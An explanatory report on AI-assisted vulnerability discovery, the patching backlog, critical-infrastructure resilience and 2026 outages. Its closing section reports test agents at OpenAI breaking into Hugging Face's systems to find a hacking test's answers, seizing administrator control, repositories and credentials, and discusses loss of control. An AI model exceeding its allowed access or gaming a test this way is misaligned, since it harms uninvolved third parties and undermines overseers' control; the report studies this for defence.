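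People also mean different things by the balance between offence and defence, such as how easy attacks are or how much damage they do. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to move it towards defence either way. For software, that means finding out which step slows defenders down.

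### Why repair takes longer than discovery

After someone finds a flaw, defenders usually have to confirm it, write a fix, release the fix and install it. Confirming the flaw means reproducing the error and checking that an outsider could reach it and that nobody has already reported it. The fix must remove the flaw without breaking anything that depends on the old behaviour. An attacker can skip all of these steps and needs only one exploitable flaw.

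Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the new code with the old. By convention, people who discover a flaw keep it private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. However, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Swire that openness about software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of them can fix them. The argument is weaker when nobody has time to make the fixes.

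Installing updates can be the slowest step. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, lists the usual reasons. The people responsible for security may have forgotten a system exists, its manufacturer may have gone out of business, or a regulator may have to approve changes, as with medical devices. Updates also need testing, and one update may require several others. Newman says CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, often needs a subpoena to learn who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system.

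Attackers have become much faster. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that a public demonstration of an exploit used to take a month or two to appear, and that criminals' ready-made tools took another month or two to include it. He said this now takes hours or days (*'Tech debt coming due'*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

### What AI can do in tests

DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

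In this contest, fixing software vulnerabilities nearly kept pace with finding them, so AI can speed up both. But the organisers judged the patches themselves, and the contest did not require volunteers to review them after work or hospitals to install them.

AI has also improved at attacks that take many steps. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on simulations of these attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. A real network may have staff who notice the intruder, so the result doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed in practice. But Ireland's health service detected an intruder several times in 2021 and didn't investigate.

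### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Under Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software. Bernardi and colleagues had recommended giving defenders access first.

By 22 May the partners had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

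Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of them by 22 May. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

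Part of the difference is who controls the code. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to persuade a stranger to accept a report, and they could pay staff to do the work.

The later figures vary with what is counted. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities in open-source projects on 22 May, including 97 that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched. By 2 November, the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patched ones. VulnCheck's independent check, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings.

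Most of the flaws discovered were in partners' own software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations, and that over 9,300 patches had been released so far.

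| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source flaws reported by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Open-source flaws reported by 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Findings public in the ledger on 2 November | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |
| Partners' and Anthropic's findings, announced 6 October | about 135,000 | over 9,300 | 7% |

The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed, and says that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. But by every count, the share of flaws with a known fix is well below the half that the defender needed in the example with 100 flaws.

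Some of the findings may not need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanner. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic claims that 94% of its findings are real. The two figures aren't directly comparable because human reviewers had not vetted the scanner's reports, and one well-studied project can't represent all the others. False reports still take up maintainers' time, whatever the average accuracy. According to the Atlantic Council, curl's lead developer said that security reports had doubled in a year.

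Only two of VulnCheck's 442 flaws are known to have led to real attacks, which VulnCheck treats as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. The number isn't conclusive, because a flaw that defenders repair before any attacker learns of it will never appear in a list of attacks. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier raised a more basic doubt about the May figures. He complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

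### Who gets in

Any list of trusted defenders leaves some of them out. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations. In October the company merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the middle level, which allows simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test. The highest level, for testing things like power grids and flight systems, is for a small group that Anthropic vets with the US government.

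Outsiders still benefit when the partners fix shared software. But a small hospital may run old programs that no partner maintains, and it may have nobody to apply for access or act on the results. A foreign operator may also hesitate to depend on vetting by the American government.

According to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站：PHP 高危漏洞被修复*, OpenAI has promised $1 billion for Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a programme that subsidises access to the company's models for organisations that run essential services with few security resources. The models are meant to help them find flaws, monitor their systems and respond to attacks. Whether this reduces harm will depend on how many flaws the organisations fix, since someone still has to check the models' work and restart the servers.

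### A backlog of 1,000 flaws

Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in software that hospitals use, maintainers fix 40 a week, and attackers get a comparable model after 16 weeks. By then, maintainers have fixed 640 flaws and 360 remain. A hospital that has installed only half of the fixes is exposed to those 360 flaws and another 320 it has not patched, for a total of 680.

Anthropic's dashboard suggests that patching 40 flaws a week is optimistic for open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched flaws rose by 532, or about 23 a week. At that rate, 632 of the 1,000 flaws would still be open after 16 weeks. Reports arrived at about 149 a week, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from roughly 1,500 to 4,460.

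In the example, defenders could clear the whole list by doubling either the repair rate or the head start. But if new flaws keep arriving faster than maintainers can fix them, a longer head start by itself only makes the list longer. Funding maintainers, or people to filter out false reports, would then do more good than funding another search.

Choosing which flaws to fix first could help even more. Daniel says attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of known flaws, and he sees no sign that the share is rising. Maintainers who could identify those 50 to 60 flaws among the 1,000 would fix them all in less than two weeks, whereas fixing flaws at random would leave about 20 of the 50 to 60 open after 16 weeks. Nobody can predict perfectly which flaws attackers will choose, and AI might let them exploit more, but fixing the most dangerous flaws first is still much better than fixing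 them in random order.

### How long the head start lasts

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its widespread availability an "adaptation buffer". Like Bernardi and colleagues, she wants society to use this time to prepare. Restricting release can lengthen the buffer a little.

One measure of defenders' head start is how far open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw from attackers, trail the best models. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this gap at about three months on average. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. In the backlog example, three months would leave about 480 flaws open and four months about 320, while eight months would be enough to fix them all.

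Those estimates are about a year old and measure general ability, so the gap in hacking skill could be quite different. Attackers also may not need to wait for an equally capable model. Anthropic says many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Defenders may therefore have already lost their head start on the simpler flaws.

Newman would delay releasing a model that is better at finding flaws until defenders have run it on widely used software and users have installed the fixes. This condition is right in principle, because a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Applied strictly, it could delay a release for years, since some users never update.

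### The flaws in PHP

PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites, provided a large test of the adaptation buffer in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the foundation that supports PHP had known of an underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. At the foundation's request, the security firm Calif began examining the code with OpenAI's tools on 30 July, and on 11 August it showed that an attacker could use the flaw. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, independently found flaws with the help of models from both Google and OpenAI.

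The two flaws could let an outsider take over a website's server without a password. AI sped up the discovery, but people still did much of the work. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes security consultant Daniel Card, who says a human decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Lee, in *PHP vulnerabilities*, reports Wiz's estimate that one of its researchers did in a week what would have taken an excellent team months.

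The repair took about ten weeks because it required major changes to PHP's engine. Maintainers, cloud companies and government agencies prepared in private and planned to release the fix on 22 October, but released it a day early after details leaked. There had probably been an earlier leak. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, and Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of them. The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* reports that attempts across Cloudflare's network rose from thousands before the announcement to hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then to millions.

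Many organisations took their websites offline until they could update. In Britain, a minister said that 32 government services were offline and four were partly unavailable, according to LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'*. The prime minister's office said that attackers had not hacked the services and that the outage affected no large public services. The disruption came from defensive shutdowns rather than an attack. The shutdowns worked partly because a council can manage without its website for a day.

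Server operators installed the fix much more slowly than attackers moved. About a week after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys found 11.2 million PHP services running a repaired version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Upgrades surged for two days, then dropped sharply. The true share of repaired services may be higher, because some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number, and another 60 million services didn't report a version. Most of the servers were still running PHP 7.4, which had received its last regular update four years earlier.

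Even so, confirmed break-ins were rare. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that the security company CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts by 23 October, partly because an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target's exact setup. Three days later, CISA said attackers were exploiting the flaws and gave federal agencies until 29 October to deal with them. After three weeks, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the control pages open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes later attacks on security equipment, some using destructive tools.

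None of these accounts attributes the attacks to AI. The documented uses of AI were finding the flaws, proving that they were dangerous and testing the repairs. Two teams found a way to exploit the original problem within weeks of each other, so an attacker with similar tools might well have been next. This weakens the objection that the problem was harmless until AI showed how to exploit it. Lee considers the episode the defenders' biggest victory so far in the age of AI, and the small number of break-ins supports him. But the victory was narrow, because it depended as much on the exploit being hard to use as on anyone installing the fix in time.

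### November 2026

PHP's maintainers released fixes for 18 more flaws on 19 November, seven of them critical. The security firm Depthfirst had found one of the critical flaws with AI models tuned for security work. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't credit AI with finding the others, and says attackers could exploit the flaws only on servers with unusual settings. Server owners who had just finished one emergency update still had to prepare another.

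Three days earlier, attackers had broken into Optimizely, whose tools let website owners test different versions of a page. They exploited a flaw in one of its products and added malicious code to some customers' pages. The code could steal payment details and redirect cryptocurrency payments. ITPro's *Optimizely hack* reports that researchers found it on the websites of 178 organisations, including CNN, IKEA and the BBC, and verified that the attackers had received stolen cryptocurrency.

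Optimizely said it had fixed the flaw and removed the code. Libnanews' *Optimizely* summarises later notices in which the company said that fewer than 5% of customers were affected and that it had no evidence so far that the attackers had extracted personal data. Neither the company's statements nor these reports attribute the attack to AI, so it shouldn't count as evidence of what AI-assisted attackers can do.

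The breach shows that quick repair can help some parties more than others. The affected customers could have kept their own servers up to date and still served the malicious code, because the flaw was at their supplier. The supplier could protect all of them by repairing one system. Part of the attack worked only on iPhones without recent updates, so visitors who had updated their iPhones were protected from that part.

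### Making less to repair

Defenders can also avoid some of the backlog by exposing less code to attackers. Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for features that outsiders could reach unnecessarily, and found almost 500 problems. In the next version of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, people who have not logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Such a change protects against undiscovered flaws in that code. Rewriting old programs in safer languages, as the Great Refactor would do, has a similar advantage. Both of the October flaws in PHP were memory-handling mistakes, which such a rewrite is meant to remove.

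For flaws that remain, OpenAI has proposed a response plan based on the PHP repair. Maintainers would first confirm the flaw and test a fix, then give a head start to companies that can protect many others, such as hosting providers. Governments and more operators would follow before the public release, and help would continue afterwards. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), the plan would choose early recipients by their protective role, the time they need and their ability to keep a secret. Each extra recipient can protect more people but may leak the details, so the PHP leak is a reason to keep the early group small and the period of secrecy short.

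OpenAI's longer-term idea is to scan the internet constantly and either warn a site's owner or repair the site automatically. Newman proposed something similar and noted that no organisation is responsible for doing this, and that anyone who scans, even with good intentions, can face legal trouble. Automatic repair would help most with forgotten systems, but their owners are also the hardest to reach for permission.

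Meanwhile, owners can change how they weigh the risk of installing an update against the risk of delaying it. Large companies used to test patches at length because a bad one could interrupt their business. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $2 million, for an expected cost of $20,000. If waiting a week for tests adds a 0.1% chance of an attack that costs $50 million, the delay has an expected cost of $50,000, so the company should install the patch at once. The calculation is different for a hospital scanner or a water pump, where a faulty update can injure someone.

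## Whether essential services can be protected in time

A water company can't stop pumping while it waits for a software fix, whereas website owners could protect themselves from the PHP flaws by going offline for a while. The company's pumps, valves and chemical dosing run on operational technology (OT), meaning computers that control physical equipment. Power stations, railways and hospitals use OT too, and much of it is decades old. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, says operators can't update these small computers on demand because the manufacturer must first certify each fix.

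Many owners don't know what equipment they have. Martin Riley of the British security company Bridewell says in Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* that any control engineer can explain how a safety system works, but can't say how many devices are connected to the network behind it. Bridewell sells help with this, but US government auditors found the same problem. Civilian agencies were told to list their networked operational technology (OT) by September 2024. Two years later, only seven of the 22 agencies the auditors reviewed had fully complied, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*.

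### Water in the United States

The United States has about 150,000 water systems, 93% of which serve fewer than 3,000 people (Axios' *Cyberattacks against U.S. water supply inspire policymakers, system operators* (2023)). Most belong to municipalities with little money for security staff. In Cavendish, Vermont, two operators run both the water supply and the wastewater plant. One of them told NPR it was scary to be all that stood between Iranian hackers and the town's water.

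Larger systems have problems as well. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found critical or high-risk security weaknesses in 97 drinking water systems that serve 26.6 million people, an average of about 274,000 per system (Help Net Security's *It’s time to sound the alarm on water sector cybersecurity* (2025)). In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity when they evaluate water systems, but it withdrew the rule after lawmakers in three states called it illegal (Bloomberg's *Iranian-Linked Hacks Expose Failure to Safeguard US Water System* (2023)).

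In late July 2026, attackers stopped the pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people. Crews took the plant offline, the town used water stored in a tank, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by controlling the pump manually. The FBI confirmed similar attacks on water and wastewater facilities in at least seven states. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, officials briefly told people to boil their water. Officials and outside experts suspected Iran, and NPR's reporting gives no sign that the attackers used AI.

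Attacks with physical effects have been rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at Gartner, worries that AI could make them more common by helping less skilled attackers learn how a plant works from public manuals and technical drawings. Attackers' lack of such knowledge has helped protect plants, since breaking into a controller is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which valve matters.

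### The OT Cyber Coalition's proposals

The OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November 2026. The paper draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity, and argues that keeping services running must become a central aim of American AI security policy. Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration aim to strengthen basic cybersecurity, help operators use AI to defend operational technology, and make services more resilient during disruptions.

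A separate October proposal for binding CISA rules on OT in federal buildings gives an idea of what the coalition means by basic cybersecurity. The rules would cover equipment lists, separated networks, remote access and tested recovery. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo objected that the proposal didn't require anyone to repair known flaws. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, replied in effect that many industrial devices can't be patched quickly without disrupting operations, so owners must also limit how far an intruder can move. Some basic measures, such as changing default passwords, are much easier than either. In 2023, hackers linked to Iran got into water controllers by looking for internet-connected devices that still had their default passwords.

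AI-assisted defence will probably help large operators first. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, industrial operators said the biggest limits on using AI for defence were a lack of AI skills and doubts about whether they could trust it. A town with two people running its water system is unlikely to have the skills or the time to check an AI system's warnings.

The coalition says attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers. The SANS survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) partly supports this. In it, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way in for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. But automated scanning is much older than today's AI, so these figures don't show how often AI was involved. Roundtables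 can't establish that, or which of the 18 recommendations would prevent the most harm. Services still need to keep running however an attack was carried out, just as Braham needed to run its pump manually regardless of who had stopped it or how.

### Keeping a service running after a successful attack

In May 2026 CISA began CI Fortify, an initiative that asks critical infrastructure operators to prepare for isolation and recovery. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes isolation as running without outside suppliers, the internet or reliable telecommunications, and recovery as restoring damaged systems while still cut off. Particle.news' *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Help Critical Infrastructure Run for Weeks* describes the goal as providing reduced service for weeks or months. Operators also need to know how much service is enough,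 and PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science, has recommended defining a minimum level of delivery for each essential service.

Few operators are close to being able to run by hand for weeks. SANS asked 696 people who work with industrial systems whether their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central computer control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15% said yes, 34% said partially and 40% didn't know. Security chiefs in a smaller SANS sample were far more confident. All of them expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the company's office systems, and 62% were counting on manual control. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 14% of these chiefs said they routinely ran technical tests of their defences.

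Separating networks stops an intruder in the office computers from reaching the machinery. The equipment and engineering cost money, and staff can no longer check a pump from home, nor can the manufacturer log in to fix it. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept internet-connected controls out of his plant because securing them would take too much time, money and expertise. Separation also leaves some routes open. Staff still have to carry updates into an isolated plant on USB drives or laptops, and 24% of respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats named such media as a way in, up from 15%. A security executive also warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that an intruder may already be inside when the operator disconnects.

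Manual operation mostly requires labour. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time workers. Two operators working 40 hours each can cover less than half of that, and they have other work to do. A small town can therefore run a pump by hand for a day but not for a month, unless neighbouring towns lend it staff. Manual skills also disappear as experienced workers retire. In the SANS survey of practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an attack or create severe operational risk.

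Spare parts tie up money in equipment that may never be used. Suppose 30 small utilities use the same $10,000 controller. Buying each of them a spare would cost $300,000, while three shared spares would cost $30,000 and probably be enough for ordinary breakdowns, but not for a coordinated attack like the one in July, which disrupted many systems within days. A spare controller is also useless without a copy of the settings it needs to run the plant, and if it has the same flaw as the old one, attackers can disable it the same way. Some operators depend heavily on a single supplier. Only 10% of the practitioners could operate indefinitely if their main automation vendor disappeared, and 58% would be down within a year.

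Rehearsing recovery takes staff away from their normal work, and a realistic drill can interrupt the service. But it can also reveal hidden dependencies, such as backup software that won't start until it contacts a licensing server on the internet. Crowell's *CISA’s CI Fortify initiative signals new expectations for critical infrastructure resilience* lists this among the things operators should check. Among organisations that tested their plans at least yearly and fully included OT in their disaster planning, 46% said they could restart their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are self-assessments, and well-run organisations probably both rehearse more and recover faster. Drills also often leave out the people who would carry out the recovery. Of the leaders surveyed, 83% said their exercises always include the office security team, but only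 58% said they always include plant managers, engineers and operators.

The main advantage of these measures over fixing known flaws is that defenders don't need to know what kind of attack is coming. The measures also work against accidents. They do little against an attack that destroys equipment before staff can take over, for example by making water pressure swing until a pipe bursts. Mechanical limits, such as a relief valve that no computer controls, would protect better against such an attack.

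### Infrastructure that depends on AI

Manual operation will get harder if AI takes over work that people now know how to do. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that the dependence runs both ways. Operators increasingly use AI to manage power grids, keep transport safe and protect communications networks. AI in turn needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications. (This is also part of the case for designating AI itself as critical infrastructure.)

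Suppose a grid company uses an AI model to plan grid restarts, and the model runs in a data centre powered by the same grid. A long blackout could shut down the data centre, and the company would lose the model when it had to restart the grid. Backup generators would delay the problem, but the company can avoid it only by keeping a way to restart the grid without the model.

Pendleton and colleagues compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher this time. An AI error at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, but a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse course. They advise applying established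 practices for introducing risky technology into critical systems now, before AI is so deeply embedded that changes become too difficult or costly.

The timing is the strongest part of the paper's argument. SANS found that 37% of industrial organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control, which means many operators can still decide how to connect it. The paper is also optimistic that the AI investment boom can support the cost of these protections. That may be true for a large power company that negotiates directly with an AI developer, but it is less clear how the money would reach a small town's water plant.

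The most dangerous connection is one that lets AI change how machinery runs, because an attacker who took it over could set a temperature or pressure higher than the equipment can bear. Of the AI systems already in industrial operation, 26% can send data or commands back to the controls, mostly through the cloud. For another 26%, the organisation didn't know whether its system could do this. According to Help Net Security, one reason is that the AI platform, the cloud host and the equipment vendor each supply part of the system, and none of them documents what the whole system can do.

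Engineers can reduce this danger without understanding the AI model. Michael Hoffman, who wrote up the survey for SANS, recommends a separate check between the AI and the controller that rejects values outside the equipment's limits, slows sudden changes and requires a person to approve anything related to safety. If a pump's safe pressure is between 3 and 6 bar, the check would refuse a command for 9 bar whether it came from a hacker, a faulty model or a tired employee. But it would not catch a harmful sequence of commands that each looked normal. Joint guidance from several governments, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) summarises it, goes further by advising operators to use AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, send plant data out to a separate AI system where possible, and keep a person involved in critical decisions.

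### The AI outages of September 2026

AI services can also fail without an attack. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions that lasted around two to three hours. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* treats them as a warning to businesses that relied on AI for daily operations. Even a business that keeps copies of its prompts and past results can't restart its provider's model.

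ITPro suggests three fallbacks: another AI model, a reduced service or a manual process. How much a second provider helps depends on whether the two fail independently. If each were down for 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, and they failed independently, both would be down together for only about half a minute a year. The September overlap is a reason not to assume independence. Providers may share suppliers, and customers who leave a failed service may overload the next one. Operators of an essential service would do best to treat a second model as a convenience and keep a manual process or a simple conventional program as a backup.

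Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thinks most businesses still use AI to speed up work rather than as a core component. If he is right, most organisations would have got through a few hours without it by working more slowly. The September disruptions are therefore weak evidence of what would happen after several years of cutting the staff who know how to work without AI.

### When the upgrade causes the outage

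Securing old systems means changing them, and changes can break things. On 25 November 2026, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of nearly 50 large companies in fields such as energy, finance and water, issued guidance on this, titled *The Warning Before the Wave*. It sets out four questions for executives: which services they must protect first, how quickly they can act on a serious weakness, whether real tests have proved that they can recover, and who is responsible for the remaining risks.

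The alliance warns that more upgrades mean more chances for equipment to break, software to behave unexpectedly, or services to be interrupted. It recommends testing changes before using them widely and adding temporary protections while permanent fixes are prepared. For instance, a utility could block outside access to a flawed controller today and replace its software next month. The advice is sensible, but big companies wrote it from their own experience. A utility with one pump can't try an update on a few pumps first, so it needs its supplier or a larger utility nearby to do the testing.

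The guidance followed a run of American outages that had alarmed the public. Microsoft's email failed on 12 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase had trouble three days later. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems on 17 November, according to the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

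The FAA's failure is the best documented. A contractor, L3Harris, was replacing an old copper line with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas because the telecommunications provider was discontinuing copper. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, testified that a technician had installed a router despite difficulties, unaware that the main fibre line was defective. Traffic then flooded the network through the backup copper line. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, which affected 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. Some radio and radar kept working, so about 3,500 aircraft already in the air could land safely. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) notes that L3Harris instead blames incompatible routers. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean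 Duffy, asked for an independent investigation.

A staged rollout might not have prevented this. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy said contractors had done the same work thousands of times without such trouble, and a similar installation in Amarillo, Texas, had been in place for about three weeks before it too began to cause problems. The FAA had allowed daytime work at remote sites because it considered the risk low. Doing such work at night, when fewer aircraft are flying, would have limited the harm from an unforeseen fault.

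The evidence that AI caused the outages is much weaker. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said on television that AI was probably responsible, but he was repeating what an unnamed person in the technology industry believed (Hindustan Times, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages*, 2026). Bedford said there was no evidence of any AI-related issue in the FAA's case (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026).

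A more plausible theory is that AI contributed indirectly, by finding flaws that organisations then hurried to fix. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton linked the National Security Agency's outage to repairs of PHP, and that two unnamed people told Nextgov that most of the other outages seemed to come from rapid patching with AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that she was fairly confident the outages were linked to newly revealed vulnerabilities, but that there was no "smoking-gun explanation" (ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*). The theory doesn't explain the FAA's failure, which began with a discontinued copper line.

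There may not have been many more outages than usual that week. Rob Karas of CISA compared the week's internet outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit" (MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026)). This doesn't measure the damage, since a nationwide halt to flights counts the same as any other outage, but it weakens the argument that so many failures in one week must share a cause.

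### What one or two years allow

Many of the most useful protections are also the quickest. Within a year, most operators could take controllers off the open internet, change default passwords, list their equipment, store copies of its settings offline and practise running it by hand. Those that use AI could limit the commands it can send to machinery. None of this needs new technology, but even simple work is easily delayed, as the federal agencies' unfinished equipment lists show. Small utilities will need people from outside to help. Project Franklin, a pilot programme supported by the hacking conference DEF CON, sends expert volunteers to rural water systems, and CISA has begun assessing a few operators' ability to run in isolation. Both efforts would have to be far larger to reach even a tenth of 150,000 water systems.

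With enough money, two years could also be long enough to separate the networks at large utilities, put spare controllers at the sites where failure would do the most harm, and set up agreements to share staff in an emergency. Money can speed up replacement within one organisation, as it has at the FAA. By November 2026 the FAA had replaced 70% of its copper communications lines, helped by the $12.5 billion that Congress approved for modernisation in July 2025. But that sum does not cover a new telecommunications network, and the November failure happened during replacement work.

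Replacing most of the OT in American water systems would take far longer. If a controller lasts 20 years, normal replacement renews only a tenth of them in two years. Replacing the OT in all 150,000 systems in that time would mean finishing about 205 systems a day without cutting off any town's water. Training enough skilled operators to run the systems by hand for weeks would also take years. Attackers will probably get better tools sooner than that, since open-weight models trail the best ones by months. For a small utility, the realistic goal by the end of 2028 is to do as well as Braham did, with water in the tank, a pump someone can run by hand and an interruption of a few hours.

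## Whether stronger outside defences help when AI agents exceed their limits

A town like Braham would benefit from being able to run a pump by hand even if an AI system had stopped the pump without anyone asking it to. People disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Some think resilience helps only against people who misuse AI, because a system beyond its developer's control would be too capable for any outside defence to stop (the argument over surviving a superintelligence). Others think the victim of a break-in needs much the same protection whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that has exceeded its limits.

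The dispute was mostly theoretical until the summer of 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI and at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked people and organisations unconnected with the tests. These incidents were milder than what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, because the testers could still switch their agents off once they noticed. But the incidents show how well the targets could protect themselves.

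### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got past its defences and broke into its systems while looking for the answers to a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level control of one cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that they reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

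Hugging Face's detection and repair worked better. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals from that system exposed the break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials OpenAI's agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It had published its account of the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came three days after that.

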